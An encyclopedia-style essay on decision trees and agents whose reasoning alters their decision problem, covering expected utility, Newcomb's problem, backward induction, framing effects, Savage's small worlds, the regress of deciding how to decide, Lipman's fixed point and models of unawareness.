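# Decision trees and agents whose own reasoning changes the decision problem

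## What a decision tree is and what it takes for granted

A decision tree is a diagram of what an agent can do, what may happen next, what she can do after that, and how much each complete course of events is worth to her. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Economists, game theorists and philosophers use decision trees for problems in which one choice leads to another or chance affects the outcome. Someone always draws the tree first, then the agent reasons over it, and then she acts.

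That order assumes that the reasoning doesn't change the tree. This is often true, but while reasoning, an agent may discover an option that nobody drew, or come to expect something of herself that changes what her options are worth. Somebody else may even reward her for the way she thinks. Whether a tree can still represent her problem depends on what it included from the start.

### The parts of a tree

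A decision tree branches out from a single point, the root. At a choice node, usually drawn as a square, the agent acts, and each branch leaving the node is one of her options. At a chance node, usually drawn as a circle, something outside her control happens, and each branch is an event with a probability. A path from the root to an endpoint is one complete course of events, which game theorists call a play. Each path ends in an outcome with a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. Spohn (2012) points out in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that the branches follow the order of time and have no causal meaning.

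Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, use a walk in the Lake District as their example. The walker can buy a newspaper and read the weather forecast, or save herself the trouble. Then she takes a waterproof or leaves it at home, and then it rains or stays dry. Without the newspaper the utilities are these:

| | Rain | No rain |
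|---|---|---|
| Takes the waterproof | 10 | 15 |
| Leaves it at home | 5 | 20 |

Buying the newspaper costs her one unit in every case. A plan names one option for every choice node the agent may reach, for instance "buy the newspaper, take the waterproof if it forecasts rain, leave it at home otherwise". Other writers call plans strategies or policies. The walker has six plans, four of which begin with buying the newspaper.

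Sometimes an agent does not know which node she has reached. Suppose the weather is already settled when the walker packs, so the rain node comes before her choice. Without a forecast, she cannot tell which of two choice nodes she is at. Game theorists group such nodes into an information set, and a plan must name the same option for every node in the set. In his lecture notes on game theory, Etessami (2016) requires that the same actions be available at each of these nodes. Otherwise the agent could tell the nodes apart by their available actions.

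### Expected utility, in trees and in tables

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it may lead to, each weighted by its probability. If the walker has no newspaper and gives rain probability r, taking the waterproof is worth 10r + 15(1 − r), or 15 − 5r. Leaving it at home is worth 20 − 15r. She should take the waterproof when r is above one half.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), still the best-known theory of choice under uncertainty, has no trees in its basic apparatus. It has a table. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, the columns are states of the world, which the agent cannot control and is uncertain about. The rows are acts, and each cell holds the consequence of that act in that state. Formally an act f is a function from states to consequences, and its expected utility is

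U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

summed over the states s.

A tree can be turned into such a table by making each plan a row and having each state specify the outcome of every chance node. The walker's plan of following the forecast becomes a row with four entries. She gets 9 if the paper forecasts rain and it rains, 14 if it forecasts rain and stays dry, 4 if it forecasts a dry day and it rains, and 19 if it forecasts a dry day correctly. For an agent who maximizes expected utility, picking the best row of the table is equivalent to working through the tree node by node. Huntley and Troffaes note that this equivalence fails for many other choice rules.

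Savage's formula gives a state the same probability whatever the agent does. That works for deciding whether to wear waterproofs, which doesn't affect the chance of rain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student for whom it fails. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The probability of the state has to depend on the act, and decision theorists disagree about what kind of dependence should count.

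The evidential formula weights each state by how probable it is given the news that the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A & S).

The causal formula, in the version that Robert Stalnaker proposed, weights each state by how probable it is that the state would obtain if the agent were to perform the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(if A were done, S would obtain) · u(A & S).

The evidential and causal formulas agree for the student but disagree in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Suppose he is right 99 times in 100 whichever she does, and utility is counted in dollars. The closed box alone is worth 990,000 on the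 evidential formula, and both boxes are worth 11,000. On the causal formula, the probability q that the million is there is the same for either act, because the prediction has already been made. The closed box alone is therefore worth 1,000,000q, and both boxes are worth 1,000 more.

Drawing this problem as a tree means taking a side between causal and evidential decision theory. The prediction happens first, so it belongs at the root, with the agent's two choice nodes in one information set. But a chance node at the root has only one set of probabilities, which applies whichever option the agent chooses, as in the causal theorist's calculation. An evidential theorist needs the prediction to come after the choice, with different probabilities for each option, and then the branches no longer follow the order of time.

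### Solving a tree from the end

The standard way to solve a decision tree is backward induction. It starts at the last choice nodes, calculates the expected utility of each option, keeps the best, and replaces each node with the value of its best option. It then repeats this for the choice nodes before them, working back to the root.

A journal asks a scholar to review a book. If she declines, someone else writes a passable review, an outcome worth 5. If she accepts, she then chooses between writing the review, which is worth 10, and failing to write it, which is worth 0. Writing is the better option at this last node, so we replace the node with its value, 10. At the root, accepting is now worth 10 and declining 5, so the solution is to accept and then write.

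The case is related to one that moral philosophers call Professor Procrastinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces it to a 1978 paper by Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith), and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made a variant of it well known in 1986. In the encyclopedia's version, the professor would agree to read a student's paper and then freely not read it. Philosophers disagree about what such a person ought to do.

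Suppose the scholar knows her habits and gives herself probability p of writing the review once she has accepted. Accepting is then worth 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p, and declining is worth 5. Declining is better whenever p is below one half; at p = 0.3, for example, accepting is worth 3.

The invitation, the outcomes and their values are the same in both calculations. What has changed is the later node, which was a choice node and is now a chance node. The corresponding tables differ in the same way. With a row for every plan, "accept and write" is there for the taking, at 10. If her later conduct is a state of the world instead, that row disappears:

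| | She would write | She would not write |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 0 |
| Decline | 5 | 5 |

The rules for drawing trees don't determine which table applies to the scholar. That depends on whether, when deciding today, she should treat what she does next month as something to decide or something to predict.

### What the tree assumes

Whoever solves a tree in this way relies on several things that appear nowhere in the diagram.

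A decision tree assumes that the agent's options are fixed and complete. Every option she has, now or later, is already a branch, and no branch stands for something she cannot do. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) describes the usual theory as maximizing within a "complete and correctly specified decision model", which he considers unattainable for most real problems. Savage knew of this difficulty and confined his theory to what he called small worlds, which *Making decisions in large worlds* describes as worlds where it is always feasible to look before you leap.

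A decision tree assumes that the probabilities do not depend on the agent's plan. It is more flexible than Savage's table, because chance nodes that follow different options can have different probabilities. The student's tree can show a better chance of passing after "study", for example. But the probabilities at a node cannot depend on anything that is not on the path to it, such as what the agent would have done at a node she never reached, or her reasons for taking this path. Huntley and Troffaes make the stronger assumption that the agent's decisions do not affect the uncertainties at all, and they say that dropping it is beyond their scope.

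One can often restore independence by describing the states differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. It is natural to treat how long she will live as the state, but that depends on what she does, so Savage would need states that describe how her body is disposed to react to smoking. This solution requires knowing what is independent of what before using the tree or table. Medicine provides that knowledge in the smoker's case, but it is much harder to get when the thing that may depend on the plan is another person's opinion of how the agent thinks.

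The payoffs do not depend on the plan either, only on the complete path, so two agents who go through the same events end up equally well off, even if one of them had meant to do something else. Backward induction needs this, since it evaluates the later part of a tree without using the rest. Huntley and Troffaes give the example of a diner who can take scones now or wait and choose between cake and ice cream. If she would plan on ice cream when she considers the whole meal, she should also prefer ice cream when she faces only the second choice. They call this property subtree perfectness, and prove that it is enough for backward induction to work, though slightly more than is necessary. Hammond gets a similar effect by definition, because he treats each choice node as the root of a new tree and disregards whatever the agent had intended before she got there.

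Finally, a decision tree leaves out the agent's deliberation. It has squares for what she does and circles for what happens to her, but no node at which she makes up her mind. Spohn objects that the ordinary models of decision theory in general include the actions and events the agent has to consider, but omit her intention and the whole state of belief and desire from which her action comes. The omission is usually harmless because that state directly affects only the action. If it also directly affects something else in the problem, the tree lacks a cause that the agent should take into account.

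### Trees as collections of plays

The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Klaus Ritzberger give the most general treatment of trees. In their *Trees and Decisions* (2003), the basic objects are plays. A node is the set of plays still possible when the agent reaches it, and choosing means moving to a smaller set. The scholar has three plays: decline (d), accept and write (w), and accept and fail (f). The root is the set {d, w, f}, the later choice node is {w, f}, and the ends are {d}, {w} and {f}. These sets form a tree because any two of them either have no play in common or one lies inside the other.

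Their first theorem is that a tree can take this form exactly when no two of its nodes have the same plays passing through them, that is, when it has no idle nodes where there is nothing to decide. Each play then serves as both a state and a consequence in Savage's sense, so trees and tables share a foundation.

The framework covers infinite trees and even decisions in continuous time, where there is no next moment. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2008), in *Trees and extensive forms*, later characterized the trees in which every combination of plans leads to exactly one outcome, and found that continuous-time problems do not meet the conditions. For example, the rule "have the lamp on if it has been on at any earlier moment, otherwise have it off" gives an option for every moment but does not determine what happens. A lamp that is always off obeys the rule. So does a lamp that is off up to and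 including noon and on at every moment after noon, since at each of those later moments it had already been on a little earlier. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, extended the approach to problems with probabilities and found a similar limit. When a problem is described by paths of action through time, the theory is well-posed only if time is essentially well-ordered (roughly, if it proceeds in steps).

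Even the most general tree still assumes that the agent's options are given in advance. Its set of plays is fixed from the start, and deliberation can only narrow it. If the agent invents an option partway through, that adds a play and so creates a new tree rather than a move within the old one.

### Three meanings of "representable"

The question whether a tree can represent a problem runs together three questions that can have different answers.

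A decision problem is representable from outside if an observer who knew the agent and the world could draw a correct tree for it. The tree is usable by the agent if she can draw it before she decides, choose by it, and find it still correct afterwards. Suppose an observer rightly gives a scholar a 0.2 chance of writing a review. If someone shows her that figure, she may be provoked into writing it, so the observer's tree may be correct only as long as she does not use it.

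Savage's theory has the same gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his states may be all the logically possible ones, those a modeller recognizes, or those the agent herself recognizes, and that only the last will do if the theory is to describe her reasoning.

The remaining question is whether an algorithm could construct or solve the tree, which differs from whether anyone can do so in practice. The chess tree is finite, so a program could in principle solve it by backward induction, but Hammond observes that even the strongest programs analyse only a small part of it and have to stop well before the result is beyond dispute. A class of questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every case correctly. Somebody may still be able to answer a particular case, so undecidability does not settle whether a single agent can construct or solve its own tree.

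Reasoning can upset the assumptions behind a tree in several ways:

- The agent may come to divide the problem into options, events and outcomes differently from the way she began.
- She may think of an option, while deliberating, that has no branch.
- She may become certain of what she will choose, and it is then unclear whether the alternatives are still options for her.
- She may expect her later self to depart from the plan, so that a later choice node has to be treated as a chance node.
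- Other people may respond to her plan or her way of deciding, so that the same acts bring different payoffs.
- Leaning towards an option may change how probable she thinks the relevant states are, and so change which option looks best.
- The problem may refer to the result of her own reasoning in such a way that no general method can work out the answer.
- She may prove or estimate what would follow from a choice by reasoning about her own decision procedure, and the conclusion may then help to determine the choice.

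## Does a tree presuppose a fixed framing of the options?

The walker in the Lake District had two options when she packed: taking the waterproof or leaving it at home. She could have divided the problem differently, with an umbrella as a further option, or with drizzle and downpour in place of rain. Somebody has to settle on one such framing before anyone can draw a tree. It seems to follow that no single tree can represent all of an agent's reasoning about a problem:

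1. A decision tree describes options, events and outcomes in certain terms, and keeps to those terms from the root to the ends.
2. Whoever draws the tree chooses the terms by reasoning that takes place before the tree exists.
3. Further reasoning can change the terms, and with them which option looks best.
4. Therefore no one tree covers the whole process, from the agent's first thoughts about the problem to her act.

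Premise 1 holds even for the very general trees of Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, whose set of plays never changes. Some people reply by denying premise 3, either because they think a rational agent's choice does not depend on how she describes her options, or because they think a particular description is already good enough for the decision at hand. Others deny premise 2 by treating thinking and framing as acts, which can have their own branches in a larger tree.

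### How a description can change a choice

The best-known evidence for premise 3 is an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two vaccination programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. The other group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second programme.

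Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, work out what a person's opinions must be like for this to happen. They model someone who considers propositions one at a time. She has an initial disposition towards each proposition, which is the verdict she would give if she considered it alone. If the propositions she has already accepted logically imply a new one or its negation, she accepts what they imply, even against her disposition. Otherwise she follows her disposition. Her decision is path-dependent if one order leads her to accept the proposition at issue and another leads her to accept its negation.

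They show that this can happen if and only if her initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent, meaning that she is disposed to accept every member of one consistent set of propositions that entails the proposition at issue, and every member of another consistent set that entails its negation. She need not be disposed to accept any outright contradiction. To prove this, suppose she has two such sets. She can go through either one first, and since it is consistent, she will accept all of it and then whatever it entails. Conversely, everything she accepts along a path follows from propositions she was initially disposed to accept, so if two paths end in opposite decisions, she must have had two such sets.

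In the disease case, a person may hold that one should not risk saving nobody when one can save some people for certain. She may also hold that one should not condemn some people to certain death when there is a chance that nobody will die. Talk of saving lives brings the first principle to mind, talk of deaths brings the second, and either is enough to determine her choice. Gold and List distinguish the logical condition from the empirical condition that the two wordings actually lead her to consider the propositions in those two orders. They leave open how often this happens. They also assume that she never revises what she has already accepted, though real people sometimes do.

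The way someone asks for a preference can have the same effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people one gamble with a 0.8 chance of winning $2 and a 0.2 chance of losing $1, and another with a 0.2 chance of winning $9 and a 0.8 chance of losing 50 cents. Both have an expected payoff of $1.40. People tended to prefer to play the first but put a higher price on the second. When the experimenters took gambles like these to a casino, 81% of the players who chose the gamble with the likelier win asked a higher price for the one with the bigger win. This matters for decision trees because the utilities at their ends have to come from questions like these.

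An agent's probabilities can also depend on how she describes events. In *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin 2007), the agent gives a weight to each event she lists, and when she splits an event in two, the weights of the parts need not sum to the weight of the original event. Suppose the walker lists rain, with weight 2, and dry weather, with weight 3. Her probability of rain is 2/5, so she leaves the waterproof at home. If she instead lists drizzle and downpour separately, each with weight 2, her probability of rain becomes 4/7, and she takes the waterproof.

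One could reply that this only shows that people are careless. An agent with consistent opinions would never reach opposite verdicts by considering the same propositions in different orders, so premise 3 would be false of her. But finding out whether one's opinions are implicitly inconsistent takes reasoning, possibly a great deal, because one has to work out what they jointly entail. The theorem also concerns the order in which someone considers a fixed list of propositions, and even a consistent agent may have no preference until she thinks of a consideration missing from the list.

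A person can also value an outcome differently under two descriptions while knowing that both describe the same thing. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon would rather follow the will of Artemis than fail his fleet, and would rather fail his fleet than murder his daughter. He knows that sacrificing Iphigenia would be both obedience and murder. Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences can be rational. Either way, a tree has one branch for the sacrifice and needs one utility at its end, so Agamemnon has to settle how to regard the act before anyone can draw his tree.

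### Savage's test for a small world

Savage knew that the terms of a decision problem could be too coarse. Anyone who followed "look before you leap" to the letter would have to choose now a detailed plan for the rest of her life. In principle, this would be a single enormous tree. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, his son Sam Savage (2020) quotes his father's remark that it is "utterly beyond our power" even to plan a picnic or play chess on this principle. The elder Savage therefore confined his theory to small worlds and asked when a small world gives the same answers as a larger one.

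A small world lumps together states that a larger world would separate. It also treats something whose value is still uncertain, such as owning a car, as a final outcome. Savage's test has two parts. First, the agent's preferences among the acts in the small world must satisfy Savage's axioms, so that some probabilities and utilities fit them. Second, those probabilities must match the probabilities of the same events in the larger world. Savage called a small world that passes both parts a microcosm, and one that passes only the first a pseudo-microcosm.

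Small worlds that fail are easy to construct. Suppose the walker can win an umbrella by betting on the weather. Rain has probability 0.5, and the umbrella is worth 9 to her if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, so owning it is worth 5 on average. A ticket that wins the umbrella only if it rains is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. A coarser description treats "umbrella" as a single outcome worth 5 and winning nothing as worth 0. The ticket is still worth 4.5 to her, so the probability of rain in this description must be 4.5 / 5 = 0.9.

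If the umbrella is the only prize, calculating with 0.9 ranks all her tickets correctly. It can rank them wrongly once somebody adds a cash prize worth 4 in any weather. With a 0.9 probability of rain, a ticket that pays the cash in dry weather is worth 0.4, and a ticket that gives the umbrella in dry weather is worth 0.5. In the larger world, the cash ticket is worth 2 and the umbrella ticket is still worth 0.5.

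Giving the umbrella one value in rain and another in dry weather can repair the coarse description. In general, expected utility theory gives the same answer for a coarse problem as for a detailed one if each coarse outcome has the average value of the details it covers, given the state and the act. But calculating that average requires knowing something about the details, and an agent who could thoroughly check her small world against the larger one would have little need for the small one.

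A similar difficulty arises when a person faces several small worlds at once. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (*Management Science*, 1992) shows that Savage's axioms justify maximizing expected utility in a small world only if gambles in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. For example, someone deciding on a job may own a house in the same town, and both would lose value if the main employer left. Without independence, the same axioms can support other formulas, including one that depends on the spread of the possible results as well as their average.

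Many small worlds are still good enough for the decision at hand. Thinking more about the newspaper's typeface, for example, won't change whether the walker should take a waterproof. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which an agent's current picture of the world is adequate for a given decision even though she will become aware of more later. Where such conditions hold, premise 3 is false for that decision, though it may be much harder for the agent to establish that they hold.

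Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, claims less for small-world analysis. In his view, people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use in them. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument by analogy that compares the agent's problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be good or bad, and sometimes another kind of argument is more convincing. On this account, premise 2 only describes how people make decisions.

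### The revision that comes before the theory

The economist Ken Binmore has defended Savage's restriction against colleagues who apply the theory to everything. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), he argues that rational choice under uncertainty in general requires more than Bayesian decision theory, as Savage's theory is usually called. His reason concerns where an agent's probabilities come from.

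In the usual account, an agent starts with a set of probabilities, called her prior, and updates them by a fixed rule as she learns things. Binmore thinks Savage had the reverse in mind. On this reading, the agent starts with gut feelings, imagines each course events might take, and asks what she would believe after it. Her answers will probably conflict. Suppose the walker feels that rain has probability 0.4, but also that it would have probability 0.9 after a forecast of rain and 0.3 after a forecast of dry weather, and that the two forecasts are equally likely. The last three judgments imply that rain has probability 0.6, not 0.4. She has to change at least one of her judgments, and whether she takes the waterproof depends on what she changes.

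Savage's axioms can show that an agent's figures conflict, but they don't determine which ones she should change. Savage faced a similar problem in Paris, when his answers to a set of choices from the French economist Maurice Allais violated his own theory. He revised his answers until they fitted. While revising, an agent may also notice possibilities she had left out and add them to her list of states. She has a consistent set of beliefs, from which one could work out a single prior, only when she has finished. After that, she can apply the updating rule mechanically, because she has already considered everything it could be applied to.

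On Binmore's reading, premise 2 therefore holds in full. The theory applies only after a process of revision that nobody has formally modeled. Premise 3 is false of an agent who has completed that process, since no further thought could surprise her. In a large world, an agent cannot complete it, and an event she never considered may make her start again.

### Thinking as a move in a larger tree

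The strongest reply to the argument is that thinking is something an agent does. It takes time and effort, and she can do more or less of it, or do something else instead. A tree can therefore have a choice node with one branch for acting now and another for thinking first. A chance node after "think" shows what she may come to believe, and later nodes can describe her options in whatever terms she has by then. Ways of framing the options can also be branches, such as "consider the programmes in terms of deaths". If the larger tree contains all the reasoning that led to the smaller one, premise 2 is false.

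The statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary maximizing of expected utility from "type II rationality", which also accounts for the cost of thinking. At first sight, a decision tree needs nothing new to include this cost. The walker could already pay one unit for a newspaper, and she could pay one unit for half an hour's thought in the same way.

Thinking differs from reading a newspaper because it usually brings out what already follows from things the agent knows, rather than adding new information. In 1967 Savage considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. His theory requires her to act on all the logical consequences of what she knows, so she ought to compute the digit, even if that costs more than she could win. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without running into paradox.

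Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, takes up Savage's question with a similar example. An agent can take either $100 or a bet on a 500-digit number that pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it is not. In one sense she has all the information she needs, but in practice she is uncertain, so a tree of her situation needs a chance node with branches for "prime" and "not prime". One of these branches is logically impossible. Lipman allows it, following the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's proposal that people can regard impossible things as possible. When the agent computes, she discovers that some of her apparent possibilities were never possible. Lipman (1999) later showed, in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, that under very weak conditions one can derive a set of states that may include impossible ones from the agent's preferences, and still use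 the language of probability and utility.

So the larger tree can represent a single episode of thinking. Suppose an agent has a safe act worth 5. She can first analyse her situation, which reduces her payoff by 1 and which she thinks has a 0.4 chance of revealing an option worth 10. If the analysis reveals nothing, she takes the safe act. Analysing is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 6, so she should analyse. How a tree can have a branch for an option nobody has thought of is a separate problem.

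### The regress

The agent had to work out that analysing was worth 6, and the calculation left out the cost of doing so. Suppose she starts off less well informed. She thinks it equally likely that the analysis has a 0.4 chance of success and that it has only a 0.1 chance. In the second case analysing is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 4.5, and the safe act is better. For 0.1 she can find out which case she is in. She now has three ways to begin:

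| What she does first | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Takes the safe act | 5 |
| Analyses without checking the odds | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 5.25 |
| Checks the odds, then does what is best | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 = 5.4 |

She should check the odds. But comparing these three ways of beginning takes effort. If that effort lowers her payoff by 0.2, following the result leaves her with 5.2, less than the 5.25 she would have had by starting to analyse straight away. She could only find that out by working out whether to compare, which also takes effort.

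Once she has finished a calculation, the time and effort it took are the same for every option she still has, so they cannot change which one is best. The regress therefore does not stop her from choosing well among the branches in front of her, but she cannot use a tree to show that drawing that same tree was worthwhile.

One way to deal with the regress is to count the effort of thinking at one level and ignore the effort at every level above it. Halpern and Pass (2014) do this for games in *Algorithmic Rationality*. In their opening example, a single player is asked whether a large random number is prime. She gets $2 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for giving up. In standard game theory, her best choice is to compute the answer, however long the number is. In their framework, she chooses a program, and her payoff is reduced by an amount that depends on the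 program and its input. For long enough numbers, the best program is one that gives up.

If computation reduces a player's payoff, a game may have no equilibrium. In Halpern and Pass's version of rock-paper-scissors, randomizing reduces the payoff more than playing a fixed move does. Against any opponent, a player can avoid this extra reduction by always playing the move that beats the opponent's most likely one, but no pair of fixed moves is stable either. Halpern and Pass assume that players know how much each program reduces their payoff, and they deduct nothing for finding the best program. They think this is appropriate for players with enough experience of the programs. The model can also include a deduction for searching for a better program, or uncertainty about running times, but then nothing is deducted for choosing among the resulting arrangements.

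Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser made a formal study of the regress itself in 1988, and Mongin (2000) gives a simpler version in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* A firm wants a rule r that tells it how much to produce at each wage e. At the first level it maximizes its profit,

U(e, r(e)).

The programmers who work out the rule also earn the wage e, so at the second level the firm subtracts their cost C₁ and maximizes

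U(e, r(e)) − C₁(e, r).

Mongin writes, "No programme automatically takes account of its own cost." The second calculation also needs programmers, and their cost is counted only at the third level.

An infinite regress is harmless if all levels above some point recommend the same thing, because the firm can stop there. Mongin shows that the firm may never reach such a point if rules that can prescribe more outputs cost more. Suppose the firm should produce a lot when wages are low and a little when they are high. If wages are low, the simple rule "produce a lot" does as well as the full rule and costs less. So the second level replaces the full rule with a simple rule for each wage. But matching simple rules to wages is again a procedure that covers both cases, so the third level replaces that too. If all simple rules cost the same, the firm produces the same quantity at every level and only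 its procedure keeps changing. In other cases, such as the agent with her analysis, the act itself can change from one level to the next.

This result depends on Mongin's assumption that one wage determines the costs at every level. He also considers the objection that real people only reason through a few levels. He replies that an economist who describes them as optimizing must still say what happens above those levels or give up the description. A firm could adopt the routine of optimizing up to some level and keeping the result. That would end the regress, but it would not be optimization. He concludes that optimizing may sometimes be irrational, though he argues for this rather than proving it as a theorem.

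Perhaps the agent needs only a reason to stop, which is the approach Lin (2014) takes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*. Roughly, the agent may stop once it is no longer obvious that thinking further about how to decide would be better than taking one of the acts she already has. She can hope to meet this standard because it is much weaker than stopping at the best possible moment. The agent in the example could meet it by starting her analysis without checking the odds, provided she did not already know that checking was better.

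A related regress arises when an agent is uncertain which decision theory is right, then uncertain how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. Trammell (2021) finds conditions under which this regress converges to a definite value for each of a finite set of acts. One condition is that the agent can measure how much better one act is than another, not only rank them.

### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman gives the most ambitious defence of the larger tree. He asks whether a model could include every way in which the agent might resolve her uncertainty, together with her uncertainty about each of those ways. If O is a set of options, U(O) is the agent's uncertainty about them and D(U(O)) is the set of options she has for resolving that uncertainty, then he is looking for a set with

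O = D(U(O)).

Such a set is a fixed point: adding ways to think about the options in it adds nothing new.

He builds it in stages. The first stage contains only the ordinary acts and the agent's uncertainty about how good they are. The next adds procedures for reducing that uncertainty. A procedure is itself a small tree that begins with a computation and, for each possible result, continues to either an act or another computation. The agent may be unsure how long a procedure will take or whether it will work, so the model needs more states to represent these doubts, then procedures for investigating them, and so on.

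The finite stages are generally not enough. A procedure may make a computation from the first stage, then one from the second, then one from the third, with no limit set in advance, and so belong to no finite stage. Lipman therefore adds transfinite stages, with a first stage after all the finite ones, another after that, and so on. He proves that the construction eventually reaches a stage at which no new procedures appear.

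Lipman's proof relies on a limit to how much a single computation can reveal. Without one, there would be at least as many computations as sets of states. Computations would then outnumber states however many states the model had, because a set always has more subsets than members. The limit can be an enormous infinite number, so it is not very restrictive. He also assumes that adding new options to the model does not change how the agent perceives the old ones. If a computation has finitely many possible results, each procedure has a maximum number of steps, and the limit on information is finite, then the finite stages are enough after all.

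Lipman argues that, at the fixed point, one can assume the agent chooses the option she perceives as best, because the model already includes everything she might do to improve her perceptions. This removes the apparent inconsistency in describing a limited reasoner as choosing an optimal procedure. He proves that the fixed point exists but gives no method for finding it. The economist modeling the agent, rather than the agent herself, goes through the stages. The agent also remains uncertain, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

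The assumption about old options bears most directly on premise 3. It is reasonable if a modeller adds options on paper without telling the agent, but an agent who actually worked up through the stages might well come to see her original options differently. The larger tree also depends on a framing, because its construction starts from the agent's first, unconsidered impressions, which Lipman takes as given. He points out that these may depend on how somebody presents the problem. If a table has 45,000 strategies and the second is better than the first in every case, she will probably notice, but she may not if the better one is in row 20,000.

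### Whether the agent can use the larger tree

The larger tree represents thought fairly well from the outside. An observer who knows the agent's first impressions, the computations she could perform and how she would respond to each result can describe her whole deliberation as a series of moves, including any changes in the terms she uses. For this observer, premise 2 is false and a single tree can cover the whole process. Lipman's theorem shows that, under his assumptions, this holds even if the agent can also think about her own thinking without end.

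To use the full tree, the agent would have to draw and solve it before doing any of the thinking it represents, but drawing and solving it is itself thinking. Even at Lipman's fixed point, she does not calculate the value of all her procedures. She takes the one that looks best to her, and that judgment depends on impressions she has not yet examined.

The agent can use part of the larger tree. It often makes sense to include a branch for an hour's analysis, with a rough cost and chance of success, and the resulting tree can be correct about everything she has still to do. But whatever part she uses, she has chosen its terms and extent by reasoning that the tree leaves out. The fixed-framing argument is therefore sound for trees that an agent uses to decide, wherever further thought could still change her choice. Whether an algorithm could always find the best point to stop thinking is a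 separate question about undecidability.

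## Options the agent thinks of only while deliberating

An agency is deciding whether to deepen a village well. It compares the cost of drilling with the value of the extra water, and then somebody points out that a deeper well could lower the water table under the neighbouring villages. The agency now has another option: it can pay for a groundwater survey before it decides. Hammond gives this as an example of a decision problem that grows while people analyse it. The agency's first tree had no branches for the survey or for damage to the neighbours, so solving it could not have shown that a survey was worth the money.

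### Improbable possibilities and missing ones

If the agency had merely thought the damage improbable, its tree would have had a branch for it, with a probability of, say, 0.01. That branch would have counted towards the expected utility of drilling, and evidence could later have raised its probability. Ordinary updating can never raise a probability of zero, but assigning zero still expresses an opinion about the damage. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives an event probability zero is certain that it won't happen, and would bet her entire wealth against it. Someone who is unaware of an event has no opinion about it or its negation.

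Unawareness also differs from ordinary ignorance. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) give the example of a doctor who was unaware of AIDS fifty years earlier. If asked what AIDS was, she would have known at once that she didn't know. She was unaware in the sense that she hadn't foreseen that such a disease could exist. An ignorant person can often pay to find out what she doesn't know, as the walker does when she buys a newspaper, but an unaware person doesn't know what to ask.

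### Why a standard state space leaves no room for unawareness

A state space is a set of states of the world, like the columns of Savage's table, and an event is a set of states. To describe an agent's knowledge, economists add a rule that picks out, for each event, the states in which she knows that it has occurred. Dekel and colleagues add a similar rule for unawareness, and require only that:

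- if she is unaware of an event, she doesn't know that it has occurred, and doesn't know that she doesn't know;
- she never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it;
- if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

She may still know that she is unaware of something, as long as she doesn't know what it is.

These requirements conflict with a standard assumption about knowledge, namely that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. Suppose that in some state she is unaware of an event E, and let F be the fact that she is unaware of E. Then she is unaware of F too, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know F. But she can never know F, so "she doesn't know F" is true in every state. There is therefore something true in every state that she doesn't know, which contradicts the assumption. Write K(E) for the states in which she knows E, U(E) for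 those in which she is unaware of it, Ω for the set of all states and ¬ for "not". Then the argument is

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω).

If K(Ω) is the whole state space, U(E) is empty, and the agent is never unaware of anything.

Weakening the assumption doesn't help much. If we require only that someone who knows an event also knows whatever it implies, then an agent who is unaware of even one event knows nothing, because every event implies Ω. Dekel and colleagues find an example that avoids both results, but it violates the modest requirement that someone who is aware of a statement knows trivial truths about it, such as that it implies itself. With that requirement added, an agent who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

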